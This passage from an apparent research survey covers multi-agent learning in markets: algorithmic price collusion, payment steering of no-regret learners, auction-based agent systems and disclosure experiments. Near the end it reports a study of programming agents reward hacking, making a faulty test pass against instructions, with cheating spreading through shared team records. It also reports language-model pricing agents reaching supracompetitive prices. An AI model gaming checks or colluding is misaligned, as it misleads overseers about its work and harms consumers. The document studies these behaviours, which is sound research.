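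Another objection is that the outcome depends on the choice of algorithm. Asker and colleagues, cited by Banchio and Skrzypacz, found that sellers colluded if they learned only about the price they had charged, but competed until prices fell to cost if they also worked out what every other price would have earned. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) similarly attributes the auction results to specific implementations in which both bidders use the same kind of Q-learning.

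Language models weaken the objection about speed because they can set prices from written instructions without first training in the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests language-model agents in a market modelled on Calvano and colleagues' market. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the prompt's wording affected how high the prices went.

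Fish and colleagues report that their results extend to first-price auctions. After each round, their bidders were shown the lowest bid that would have won, the same information that made the Q-learning bidders competitive. Disclosing this information may therefore be a weaker remedy for agents that can reason about future rounds.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that these studies mostly use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real companies use different models and private prompts, update them at different times and have different information, and any of these differences might break up collusion. However, *Institutional AI* describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers, despite their different roles, independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of language-model shopping agents and harmed consumers.

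### Paying learners to change course

Learners can also settle on a poor equilibrium without colluding. In the earlier channel example, two agents that start on channel B stay there, although both would do better if both used channel A. If the agents belong to other people, the designer can't rewrite their objectives but may be able to pay them to move.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies how much such steering costs. It assumes only that the agents are *no-regret* learners, meaning that their average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best single strategy throughout, given what the others did. Many standard algorithms have this no-regret property, but the Q-learning bidders in first-price auctions did not. When both bid 0.30, each gained 0.35 on average,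 but a constant bid of 0.35 would have earned 0.65.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* explains that no-regret learning leads only to a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no agent would gain on average by committing to one fixed action. That alone does not guarantee a good outcome, or even a Nash equilibrium. In some games, a theorem gives a lower bound on total welfare at such an equilibrium, but the designer may want more than this minimum.

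Suppose the agents in the channel example earn 1 each if both use A, 0.5 each if both use B, and nothing otherwise. The designer offers a bonus of 0.1 for using A, plus a further 1 to an agent that uses A while the other uses B.

| | Other agent uses A | Other agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Use A | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 0 + 1.1 = 1.1 |
| Use B | 0 | 0.5 |

Channel A is now a dominant strategy, so no-regret learners move to it. Once both are there, the designer stops paying the larger amount and pays only the bonus. The bonus can be smaller if the game lasts longer, because the agents have more time to learn that A is better. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the average payment. The next table applies their formula to two agents whose regret after *T* rounds is at most √*T*, measured as a share of the largest possible reward.

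| Rounds | Bonus per round | Limit on average payment to each agent | Limit on total payment to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.09 | 0.18 | 179,000 |
| 100 million | 0.03 | 0.06 | 5.7 million |

The average payment shrinks towards zero, but the total keeps growing, and no fixed total is enough for every group of no-regret learners. Zhang and colleagues show this with two agents that leave the worse equilibrium only in rounds when the designer's current offer makes it worthwhile. Each of those rounds costs the designer more than half a unit, so a budget of 100 runs out within 200 of them. Those rounds are too few for the agents to build up much regret, so they still count as no-regret learners.

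Steering agents with payments is harder when they act in sequence and the designer sees only what they did, not what they would have done in situations that never arose. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which each agent can hunt hare alone for a safe reward or join a stag hunt that succeeds only if everyone joins. If all the agents are hunting hare, the designer has to persuade someone to switch. A general payment for hunting stag would continue even after everyone had switched. A payment only for joining a hunt that others abandon would stop at that point, but the designer rarely sees an agent join such a hunt, so the payment has to be very large. The required payment grows with the number of agents, so no fixed cap on payments works for every game.

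Steering becomes possible again if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, but it is slow. Under the proven limits, halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times in the simpler setting. In simulations, however, a cap of eight times the largest normal reward was enough to bring a standard learning algorithm to exactly the intended equilibrium in most of the games Zhang and colleagues tried.

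Payments alone can also fail if the target equilibrium requires agents to randomise. The designer must then also send recommendations, like the mediator that tosses a coin to choose a message format.

If the target isn't an equilibrium without payments, the designer has to keep paying. In the road network, each of the six travellers would need a payment of at least 2 on every trip to stay off the link. The designer would spend 12 to reduce total travel time by 54, which may be worthwhile, but with the toll nobody would pay anything. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) proves that in some games a designer who can only inform and reward the agents must keep paying a constant amount on average.

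All of this assumes that the designer knows what the agents want. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how a designer can find out. The designer keeps adjusting the payments to make the agent's total reward as low as possible, while the agent tries to raise it. If one action is worth 0.7 to the agent and another 0.4, the average payment for the second settles at 0.3 more than for the first. The designer learns only the difference in value, which is enough to predict the agent's choices. Simply raising the payment for one action until the agent switches is unreliable, because a no-regret learner's behaviour also depends on earlier payments.

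With several agents, this first method could take an enormous number of rounds. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) reduced the number considerably in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*. For two agents with three actions each, the main term in the limit on rounds falls from about 4.1 million to 72, each divided by the square of the required precision. The term still grows with the number of possible combinations of actions. For ten agents with two actions each, it is about a million divided by the square of the precision, so learning their preferences to within 0.1 could take on the order of 100 million rounds.

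Yorulmaz and Başar also showed that a designer who sees only the agents' actions can simultaneously learn their preferences, work out the best equilibrium and steer them to it, which Zhang and colleagues had left as an open problem. Yorulmaz and Başar's method uses signals to separate different learning tasks, and requires each agent to learn separately under each signal. A designer can build agents that do this, but a rival's agent or a language model whose prompt contains the whole history of play may not learn this way.

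### From simulated agents to real ones

Simulations can show that a certain kind of agent can collude or avoid congestion, but not how often real agents do. The results can change with settings that an outsider wouldn't know, such as how much a bidder values the future or whether it updates its estimates for bids it didn't make. A researcher can try many settings but can't tell from the simulation which ones companies use.

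The simulations also kept conditions fixed. The routers faced the same traffic in every wave, and the bidders always valued the item at 1. Banchio and Skrzypacz leave open what happens when bidders have different or changing values. The simulated bidders also kept their algorithms to the end, whereas real owners may replace one that is losing money long before a million auctions have passed.

A researcher who simulates a market knows the competitive price exactly, because they chose the sellers' costs and the buyers' demand. An investigator who sees a high price in a real market has to estimate both before concluding that the sellers' algorithms have learned to collude.

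## Experiments in which agents bid for the right to act

In the simulated markets, agents competed for items and customers. A designer can also use a market to decide which of several agents working on the same job acts next. Most systems built from language models leave this decision to an *orchestrator*, a central model or program that plans the steps.

A market can also divide credit among agents when the reward arrives only at the end of a job, because the agents pay each other along the way. With difference objectives, the designer may have to rerun the job once for each agent, leaving that agent out.

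### The bucket brigade

Holland (1985) designed a market in which simple rules, each with a condition and an action, bid for the right to act. A rule bids when its condition matches the current situation, and the winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it. Holland compared each rule to a "middleman", because it buys a situation, changes it and sells the result. The method is called the *bucket brigade* because money passes back along the line of rules.

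Suppose three agents answer a question. A fetcher finds a document, an extractor takes the relevant figure from it, and a writer composes the answer. A correct answer earns 100, and each agent spends 10 on computing.

| Agent | Pays | Spends on computing | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetcher | 10 to the system | 10 | 30 from the extractor | 10 |
| Extractor | 30 to the fetcher | 10 | 60 from the writer | 20 |
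| Writer | 60 to the extractor | 10 | 100 as the reward | 30 |

Each agent only has to learn what the next one will pay. A fetcher that brings the wrong document, for example, gets no bid from the extractor and loses 20. If a second writer bids 70, it replaces the first, and the extractor's profit rises to 30. Rival extractors can then afford to bid more than 30, which raises the fetcher's income. With enough competition, the bids approach 70, 80 and 90, which is what the job is worth at each stage after subtracting the remaining computing costs.

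### Property and money in the Hayek machine

In Holland's system, a rule's bid is its strength (its accumulated money) multiplied by the specificity of its condition and a constant. If the constant is 1/8, a rule with a strength of 40 and a specificity of 6 bids 30. A rich rule can therefore outbid a poorer one whose action is worth more. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber write in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that Holland's system can also create money from nothing, which can cause inflation.

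Eric Baum's *Hayek machine*, named after the economist, has stricter rules:

- One agent at a time owns the right to act, and sells it to the highest bidder.
- The owner collects any reward from its action, plus the price the next owner pays.
- An agent's bid is separate from its wealth.
- Wealthy agents create new agents, give them starting money and take a share of their profits.
- Agents pay tax, and those that run out of money disappear.

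Baum, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, argued that when agents bid for the right to act, prices come to estimate future reward, so the auction selects the agent with the highest estimate. Baum tested the system on puzzles that involve copying a stack of coloured blocks. Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, reported that it solved more complex puzzles of this kind than any earlier learning algorithm. Given intermediate rewards and some simple features, it learned to solve arbitrary puzzles of this kind efficiently.

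Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version, with some changes, and found it hard to keep stable. When they started it with five agents known to solve every such puzzle, it built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 attempts. Progress slowed when they let these agents create others, probably because newcomers always outbid the existing agents and disrupted a working team. Without the five agents, the system typically stalled at stacks of five blocks. It did learn a small navigation task that required one bit of memory, and the population shrank from about a thousand agents to eight.

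### A theorem for short-sighted bidders

Earlier bidding systems had no proof that self-interested bidding would serve the whole system. In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) changed the auction and supplied one. The winner pays the second-highest bid, while the previous winner receives the highest bid. Each agent tries to maximise its profit from the current transaction and ignores auctions it might win later.

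Chang and colleagues proved that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium when each bids the full value of its action, which is the expected total reward if that agent acts now and the best agent acts at every later step. The highest bidder is then always the best agent to act, so the system follows its optimal policy.

The bids in the three-step job can be worked out backwards from the last step, which is worth 90 to the writer. In a second-price auction, the writer's best bid is 90 whatever the others do. The extractor can expect to sell for 90, so it bids 80, and the fetcher bids 70. If a second extractor spends only 2 on computing but gets the figure wrong half the time, and the writer can tell when it is wrong, that extractor expects to sell for 45 on average. It bids 43 and loses to the more accurate extractor.

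Full-value bidding is not a dominant strategy in general, because the value of winning depends on later bids. But if the number of steps is limited, it is the only equilibrium that survives after repeatedly ruling out bids that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

The weak point is the difference between the two highest bids. If the writer has no rival, it pays nothing while the extractor receives 90, so someone outside the market has to supply the money. The writer could bid 500 without paying more, and the extractor would then value its own step at 490. Chang and colleagues call this a *market bubble*. They fix it by including at least two copies of every agent. Copies value each step equally, so in the equilibrium the two highest bids match and the seller receives what the buyer pays.

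The copies are also meant to keep agents away from bad equilibria, like the one in the slot auction where C reports 20 and the others report 0. Adding copies doesn't rule these out in theory, since all the other agents could still bid 0. But in the main experiments, copies shared one bidding network, so if one agent bid far too much, its copy would too. Whichever won would pay close to its own bid and learn to bid less.

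### What the copies did in practice

In the simplest test, four actions earned 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Agents with copies learned to bid closest to these amounts and chose the best action most reliably. Longer tasks were harder because even copies rarely bid exactly the same amount when they learn by varying their bids at random, so some of the gap between the two highest bids remained.

One longer task was a row of six positions with a reward of 0.8 at the right-hand end. Under the theorem's payment rule, agents bid close to the correct values, but the agent that moved left outbid the one that moved right, both with and without copies. A modified, *credit-conserving* rule worked best, in which the buyer pays the second-highest bid and the seller receives the same amount. It still needed copies. Without them, the second-highest bid shrank at each step back from the reward, until the agents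 were bidding almost nothing.

In another task, the lack of a competing bidder changed what the whole system did. The agents could earn 0.5 per step by alternating between two positions, or 0.3 per step by staying at one of them. Without copies of the agents, only one had a good action at the other position, so the second-highest bid there was 0, and an agent that moved the system there received nothing for it. The system therefore stayed where it was. Adding copies gave the other position a realistic price, and the system earned more.

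Chang and colleagues also gave agents more complex actions. In a two-room maze, one agent had learned to open a door, another to reach a green square and a third to reach a blue square. When the reward moved from green to blue, the bidding agents adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same three skills, though the comparison averaged only three training runs. In another task, agents learned to rotate and shift images of digits until an existing classifier recognised about 93% of them.

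### Between perfect competition and none

Copies cause a problem if agents have different owners. In the three-step job with copies, the extractor pays 80, spends 10 and sells for 90, so it makes no profit. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, a Google study from October, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) point out that an owner facing any risk would stay out of such a market. An owner also wouldn't copy its own agent, because competition from the copy would eliminate its profit.

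Gemp and colleagues tested the opposite extreme in a simulated network of translators, where a finished translation earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, and going through Spanish cost $0.02. With only one translator for each pair of languages, buyers that faced no competition bid almost nothing. The translators that sold to them could not recover their costs and went bankrupt, which left other buyers without competition, and the failure spread until the market collapsed.

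The market recovered when several translators with slightly different costs served each language pair. Competition raised the bids, but the cheapest translator could still bid less than the job was worth to it and keep the difference. The agents found the cheapest route from French to Korean, which cost $0.04. Only two of the four bidding methods Gemp and colleagues tried kept the market working with two translators per pair, but all four did with four translators per pair.

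The next table compares three auction rules at the last step of the question-answering job. One writer spends 10 on computing and a rival spends 20, so the step is worth 90 to the first and 80 to the second.

| Rule | Winner pays | Seller receives | Who covers the gap | With both writers | With only the first writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | second-highest bid | highest bid | the platform | writer pays 80, extractor gets 90 | writer pays 0, extractor gets 90 |
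| Credit-conserving | second-highest bid | second-highest bid | no gap | writer pays 80, extractor gets 80 | both figures are 0 |
| First-price (bucket brigade) | its own bid | the same bid | no gap | both figures are just over 80 | both figures are close to 0 |

Gemp and colleagues prefer the first-price rule. They object that second-price auctions can require unlimited subsidies (the platform had to add $0.88 at one point in the translation network) and that the credit-conserving rule passes too little back to earlier agents. The second objection is less convincing, because the two rules without subsidies pass back almost the same amount in the table, and all three rules worked in the translation network once there were enough competitors.

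If one owner runs every agent and money is only a score, subsidies and zero profits do no harm, so copying agents remains an option. But bubbles can still lead the system to choose the wrong agent.

### Markets against a central agent

Gemp and colleagues then used auctions to organise language models. The models did not change, but each agent had a small separate network that learned how much to bid. In a test called News Market, agents searched four archives of invented articles, and a sales agent combined the findings into an answer. In HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from more than one text, ten agents could each read one paragraph and three others could answer.

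The central alternative was ReAct, in which one model alternates between reasoning and using tools. All the market agents used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Costs are in US cents per task and include all spending on running the market.

| System | News Market: success | News Market: cost | HotpotQA: success | HotpotQA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent, same small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
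| Market, mirror descent bidding | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO bidding | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| Central agent, larger model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

On News Market, the better market was 25 percentage points more accurate than the central agent with the same model, at about three times the cost. On HotpotQA, it only matched that agent's accuracy, at about eight times the cost. The larger central model was more accurate than the market on both tests, but cost about ten times as much on News Market and five times as much on HotpotQA.

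How agents learned to bid mattered more on News Market than whether there was a market. *Mirror descent* lowers an agent's bid after a win and raises it after a loss. *PPO*, a general method of learning from rewards, compares each profit with the agent's recent average. When competition increased, a PPO agent that raised its bid and still lost earned zero. Because this was below its average, the agent learned to lower its bids even though it needed to raise them.

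PPO did well in a third test, on competition mathematics. Agents bid to propose, check or revise a solution, and another agent could bid to submit it. The auction reached 74.8% accuracy with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. A central model told to decide when to revise reached 72.6% with 0.24 revisions, and always revising twice reached 71.8%.

These markets were only partly decentralised. In News Market and HotpotQA, a central model called the assessor rated each agent's usefulness from 0 to 10 before every auction, and the bidding networks used those scores. The assessor's instructions for News Market required it to give the sales agent 0 or 1 until the necessary facts had been gathered, and to rate agents with missing data highly. The assessor therefore did part of an orchestrator's job, and its contribution can't be separated from the auction's in the comparison with ReAct. The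 assessor also accounted for about 94% of the market's cost on HotpotQA.

### A population that goes bankrupt and renews itself

The agents in Gemp's markets learned what to bid but never changed how they worked. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) instead keeps each agent's bid fixed and changes how the agents work. Its agents are prompts for one shared language model. Each prompt specifies when the agent should become active and what it should do, and each agent has some wealth.

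As in the bucket brigade, the winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects the reward for the result. All agents pay rent from time to time. The system removes agents that run out of money and replaces some with new agents that use corrected versions of their prompts, which Qi and colleagues call *exploration*. It also creates variations on the prompts of the richest agents, which they call *exploitation*.

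A new agent bids slightly more than the highest competing bid the first time it is eligible to act, and keeps that bid. Suppose the writer's step is worth 90 and the current writer bids 60. An equally good newcomer bids 61, profits and survives, and the next one bids 62. This continues until a newcomer bids 91, loses 1 each time it acts and eventually goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the step's true value if payoffs are stable and good newcomers keep arriving. Payoffs are unlikely to be stable while the other agents' prompts keep changing.

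Bad newcomers also win their first auction, which probably disrupted Kwee and colleagues' blocks-puzzle experiment too. *Economy of Minds* limits the damage by replaying a task after a bankruptcy and restoring the surviving agents' wealth.

Qi and colleagues tested the system on mathematics, financial research, scientific research, the design of chip operations and the cost of sending data between cloud services. Most of the agents were deliberately limited, for example to one tool or short outputs. The baselines included a single agent with no such limits; GEA, in which unrestricted agents share experience and improve; and OpenEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites a program.

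| Task | Economy of Minds, mean | Economy of Minds, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH), accuracy | 43.9% | 57.0% | 51.9%, single agent |
| Financial research, accuracy | 52.5% | 65.0% | 45.0%, single agent; 50.0%, GEA |
| Scientific research, accuracy | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA: mean 1.8%, best 5.0% |
| Chip operations, energy × delay (lower is better) | 39.3, only figure given | | 43.1, single agent |
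| Data transfer, cost (lower is better) | 673 | 657 | 930, OpenEvolve |

In mathematics, the market of limited agents scored 57.0% in its best run but averaged 43.9%, 8 points below the single agent's 51.9%. Qi and colleagues use the 57.0% in their main comparison and conclude that the market wins. They identify it as the best run, and report the mean, in their table of ablations (tests that change or remove one part of the system), but do not reconcile the two results. The single agent's score is also an officially reported figure for the model, Llama 3.1 8B, and not a result from their own runs. The mean therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that training greatly improved a population that started at 15.9%.

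Other results have similar problems. The finance and science tests each had 20 tasks, so one task is worth 5 points, and the mean advantage over GEA in finance is half a task. The headline figure for finance is 60.0%, which is neither the mean nor the best result in the ablations. In science, the best result is the highest of several measurements taken during training. The data-transfer result is stronger, because even the mean cost is 28% below OpenEvolve's, after 30 rounds instead of 300.

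### How much of the coordination emerged

Qi and colleagues present their system as an alternative to "engineering coordination". The finance ablations suggest that replacing agents mattered more than the auctions did.

| Version of the system | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without variations on successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
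| Without corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing auctions lowered the mean score by 4.5 points, less than one test task is worth. Removing either of the two ways of creating new agents lowered it by at least 19 points, to well below the 45.0% the population scored before any training. In mathematics, raising the rent tenfold or changing the reward lowered the mean score by 2 to 5 points.

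Some coordination did arise without anyone specifying it. In one early science task, the agents took ten steps, with a verifier repeatedly checking the work. As the prompts evolved, the agent that did the calculations began to count equations and check its own results. A later task took only three steps, although verifiers were still available, while another that needed more checking took ten. In the data-transfer task, agents learned to run light checks before a resource-intensive evaluation. When Qi and colleagues added an agent with every tool to the finance task, it did not take over from the specialists.

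The designers chose the roles in advance, such as planner, executor and verifier, and decided which tools each could use. They set the rent, the population limits and the rule for newcomers' bids, and also tried bids written by the model, equal bids and bids proportional to wealth. In the science task, they restricted consecutive turns by the same role and controlled who could give the final answer. In the data-transfer task, only finalisers could bid near the end. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, an account from one of the institutions behind the project, credits "better rules for coordinating groups of models".

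The designers also chose the order of the training problems. The mathematics agents finished at about 57% when they started with easy problems and moved on to harder ones, compared with about 47% when the order was reversed.

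## Controlled experiments with language-model agents in shared markets and teams

Gemp and colleagues compared a market with a central agent, but the two systems differed in several ways, so it was hard to tell what caused the difference in results. Other researchers have kept the models, rules and goals fixed and changed only what the agents can see. If the outcome then changes, the information is the cause, at least for that model and prompt.

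### Telling traders each other's values

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in three kinds of market. In the main experiments, copies of one model played every role, and each agent had instructions in its prompt to maximise its own gain. At the lowest of three disclosure levels, agents had only the information in the second column below.

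| Market | Every agent knows | Coarse disclosure adds | Full disclosure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents swap two goods | both inventories and its own values | which good the other prefers | the other's exact values |
| A buyer and a seller bargain over one item | its own value or cost | whether the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost | both figures |
| Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price | its own value or cost | the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost | every value and cost |

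Blackwell's theorem that free information never hurts a lone decision-maker doesn't apply here, because each agent also responds to what the other has learned.

One of the swapping markets shows what can go wrong. Agent A has two units of X and one of Y, and agent B has one of X and two of Y. A values each X at 45 and each Y at 55, while B values each X at 95 and each Y at 5.

| A gives | B gives | A's gain | B's gain | Total gain |
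|---|---|---|---|---|
| one X | one Y | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| two X | two Y | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| one X | two Y | 65 | 85 | 150 |

Suppose A knows only that B prefers X to Y. B must then gain from any equal swap of its Y for A's X, and the best such swap for A is two for two, which also gives the highest combined gain. A would rather give one X for two Y, but B might refuse. If B valued X at 55 and Y at 45, for example, it would lose 35. When A sees B's exact values, it learns that B would actually gain 85 from this trade, so A can safely demand it. Compared with the two-for-two swap, A gains 45 more and B gains 95 less.

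In a market with these quantities, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 made these three trades: one for one when they knew only their own values, two for two under coarse disclosure, and one for two under full disclosure. Erdogan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and it isn't typical of Claude Sonnet 5, which did better on average with exact values.

In the auctions, the same temptation can prevent a trade. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and it costs the seller 40. If the buyer bids 70 and the seller asks 50, they trade at 60 and each gains 20. If each knows the other's value or cost, the buyer may bid only 50, since the seller would still profit at that price,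 and the seller may ask 70, since the buyer would still gain. The bid is then below the asking price, so they don't trade and lose the possible combined gain of 40.

The next table gives the total gains that some of the models achieved, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Market | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
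| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

### Good offers that did not become trades

A poor result can mean that the agents never found a good trade, or that they found one and didn't agree to it. Erdogan and colleagues distinguished these cases by comparing the best acceptable offer anyone made with the final outcome. For auctions, which have no offers and replies, they calculated what the pairs would have gained if every profitable pair had traded.

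In the auctions, this figure was above 99% of the maximum for every model under both coarse and full disclosure. The auctions therefore matched the right buyers and sellers, and almost all the losses came from incompatible prices. Under full disclosure, sellers asked for prices further above their costs in all ten models, and buyers bid further below their values in nine. Total gains fell for every model except Gemini 3.7 Flash.

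The damage was greatest where even the least valuable efficient trade was worth 35 to 50. Where that trade was worth only 2 to 8, several models completed more trades with full disclosure, probably because the disclosed figures left little doubt about the price.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, private information causes lost trades, yet here agents lost more trades when they had no private information. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't guarantee that agents will trade once everything is known. In the invented example, both agents naming 60 is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both naming any other price between 40 and 80. Each agent submits one price without discussion, so each has to guess which equilibrium the other expects.

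In the swapping markets, disclosing exact values helped agents find better trades but also encouraged counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain and lowered the total gain. When the second agent had more to gain from such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.50 of them per negotiation with exact values, up from 0.63 with coarse disclosure. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5%. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers with exact values, but it achieved higher totals. Under coarse disclosure it had reached only 68.9% of the maximum total, compared with 97.7% for GPT-6 Sol, so it had much more room to find better trades.

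If this explanation is right, exact values should help more when good trades are harder to find. In Erdogan and colleagues' markets with ten goods, full disclosure beat coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models and made almost no difference for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full disclosure when there were two goods, rose from 63.8% with coarse disclosure to 80.4% with full disclosure. However, the experiment used only 12 of these markets, and six were copies of the others with the goods renamed.

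The prompt may have contributed to the hard bargaining. It told agents to calculate the other side's gain whenever they had its exact values, and not to accept an offer merely because it was profitable. Agents with gentler instructions might use the same information less aggressively.

### What counts as a better outcome

When agents bargain over a single item, every deal in a given market produces the same total gain, so Erdogan and colleagues scored the agents on how evenly they split it. The score is 1 for an equal split and 0 for no deal. If the item is worth 80 to the buyer and costs the seller 40, a price of 60 scores 1 and a price of 42 scores 0.19.

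When Grok 4.7 could exchange up to six messages, full disclosure raised its rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, but its overall score fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Sellers that made the first offer kept 98.7% of the gain, and those that moved second kept 17.4%. The agents proposed fair prices, with an average score of 0.97 for the best offer, but settled on other prices. Full disclosure was therefore an improvement for a designer who cares only about total gains, but a failure for one who also cares about how they are split.

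When only one offer and one reply are possible, game theory predicts that a proposer who knows both figures will offer the other side almost nothing, because the only alternative is no deal. GPT-5.1 came close to this prediction. Under full disclosure, GPT-5.1 sellers kept 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. Under coarse disclosure, the shares were 68.8% and 27.4%.

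The designer can also give exact values to a mediator instead of the traders. In a test with four models, two copies of a model traded while a third proposed a swap that would maximise their total value, which the traders could only accept or refuse. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum, while traders negotiating directly in the same markets did better with rankings than with exact values. With less information, the mediator did worse than direct negotiation because it couldn't learn from conversation. The mediator had a different goal from the traders, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of who receives the information.

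### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

In these markets, each agent's gain depends directly on what the others do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied programming agents whose results didn't depend on each other. Each worked on its own copy of a problem, and an automatic check accepted code that passed a set of visible tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

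Vaid preregistered 17 experiments covering 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Many of the experiments varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. The figures below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A team record containing only honest work | 4% |
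| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected in all but one of 172 cases | 34% |

The agents therefore influenced one another through what they could see, though not through their rewards. The check treated each agent's code the same way whatever its teammates submitted, so a designer who looked only at the rewards would have concluded that the agents were independent.

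A cheat in the record could lead agents to think cheating is allowed, or it could show them how to do it. The labels matter a great deal even though the code was often identical, which supports the first explanation. But many agents copied cheats marked as rejected, and an anonymous snippet of working code raised cheating by agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so the demonstration also seems to matter.

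In teams that started with an empty record, and so had nothing to copy, 33% of agents cheated in the first round despite a rule against it. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which accurately stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone with an empty record cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

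Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

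This gap probably overstates how much agents copied, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random. If a problem leads many agents to cheat, each of them also has more cheating neighbours. On the second problem, agents cheated in none of their 3,055 submissions, despite the planted cheater. In the first round of the first problem, about 21 agents per network cheated, although only six could see the planted cheat. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. The experiments that changed only the record are better evidence of copying.

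Warnings worked best when the system hadn't yet accepted the cheat. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the record showed it as accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. An honest agent's note in the record explaining why it had stopped made almost no difference.

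Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation, even when the new problem's record was empty. Of these agents, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting new agents for new tasks may therefore limit the spread of cheating. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

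### Offers that arrive first

Agents may also respond to the order in which information reaches them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for an order. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, 60%, when hiring contractors, and it chose the third offer only 13.3% of the time. The order of the search results made little difference to the leading models.

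Taking the first offer harms the customer only when a better one arrives later. If a restaurant that replies at once with a price of $14 beats one that replies a second later with $11, businesses have more reason to invest in fast replies than in low prices.

When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results shown to customers' agents from 3 to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. With more poor matches on the list, the first offer was more likely to be bad.

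A platform could hold all offers for a fixed time and deliver them together, as a sealed-bid auction does. That would help only if the agent then compared them. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose from pairs and triples of hotels. Five models, all fairly small, chose the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. Of the rest, 21 clearly preferred lower prices and two hardly responded to price.

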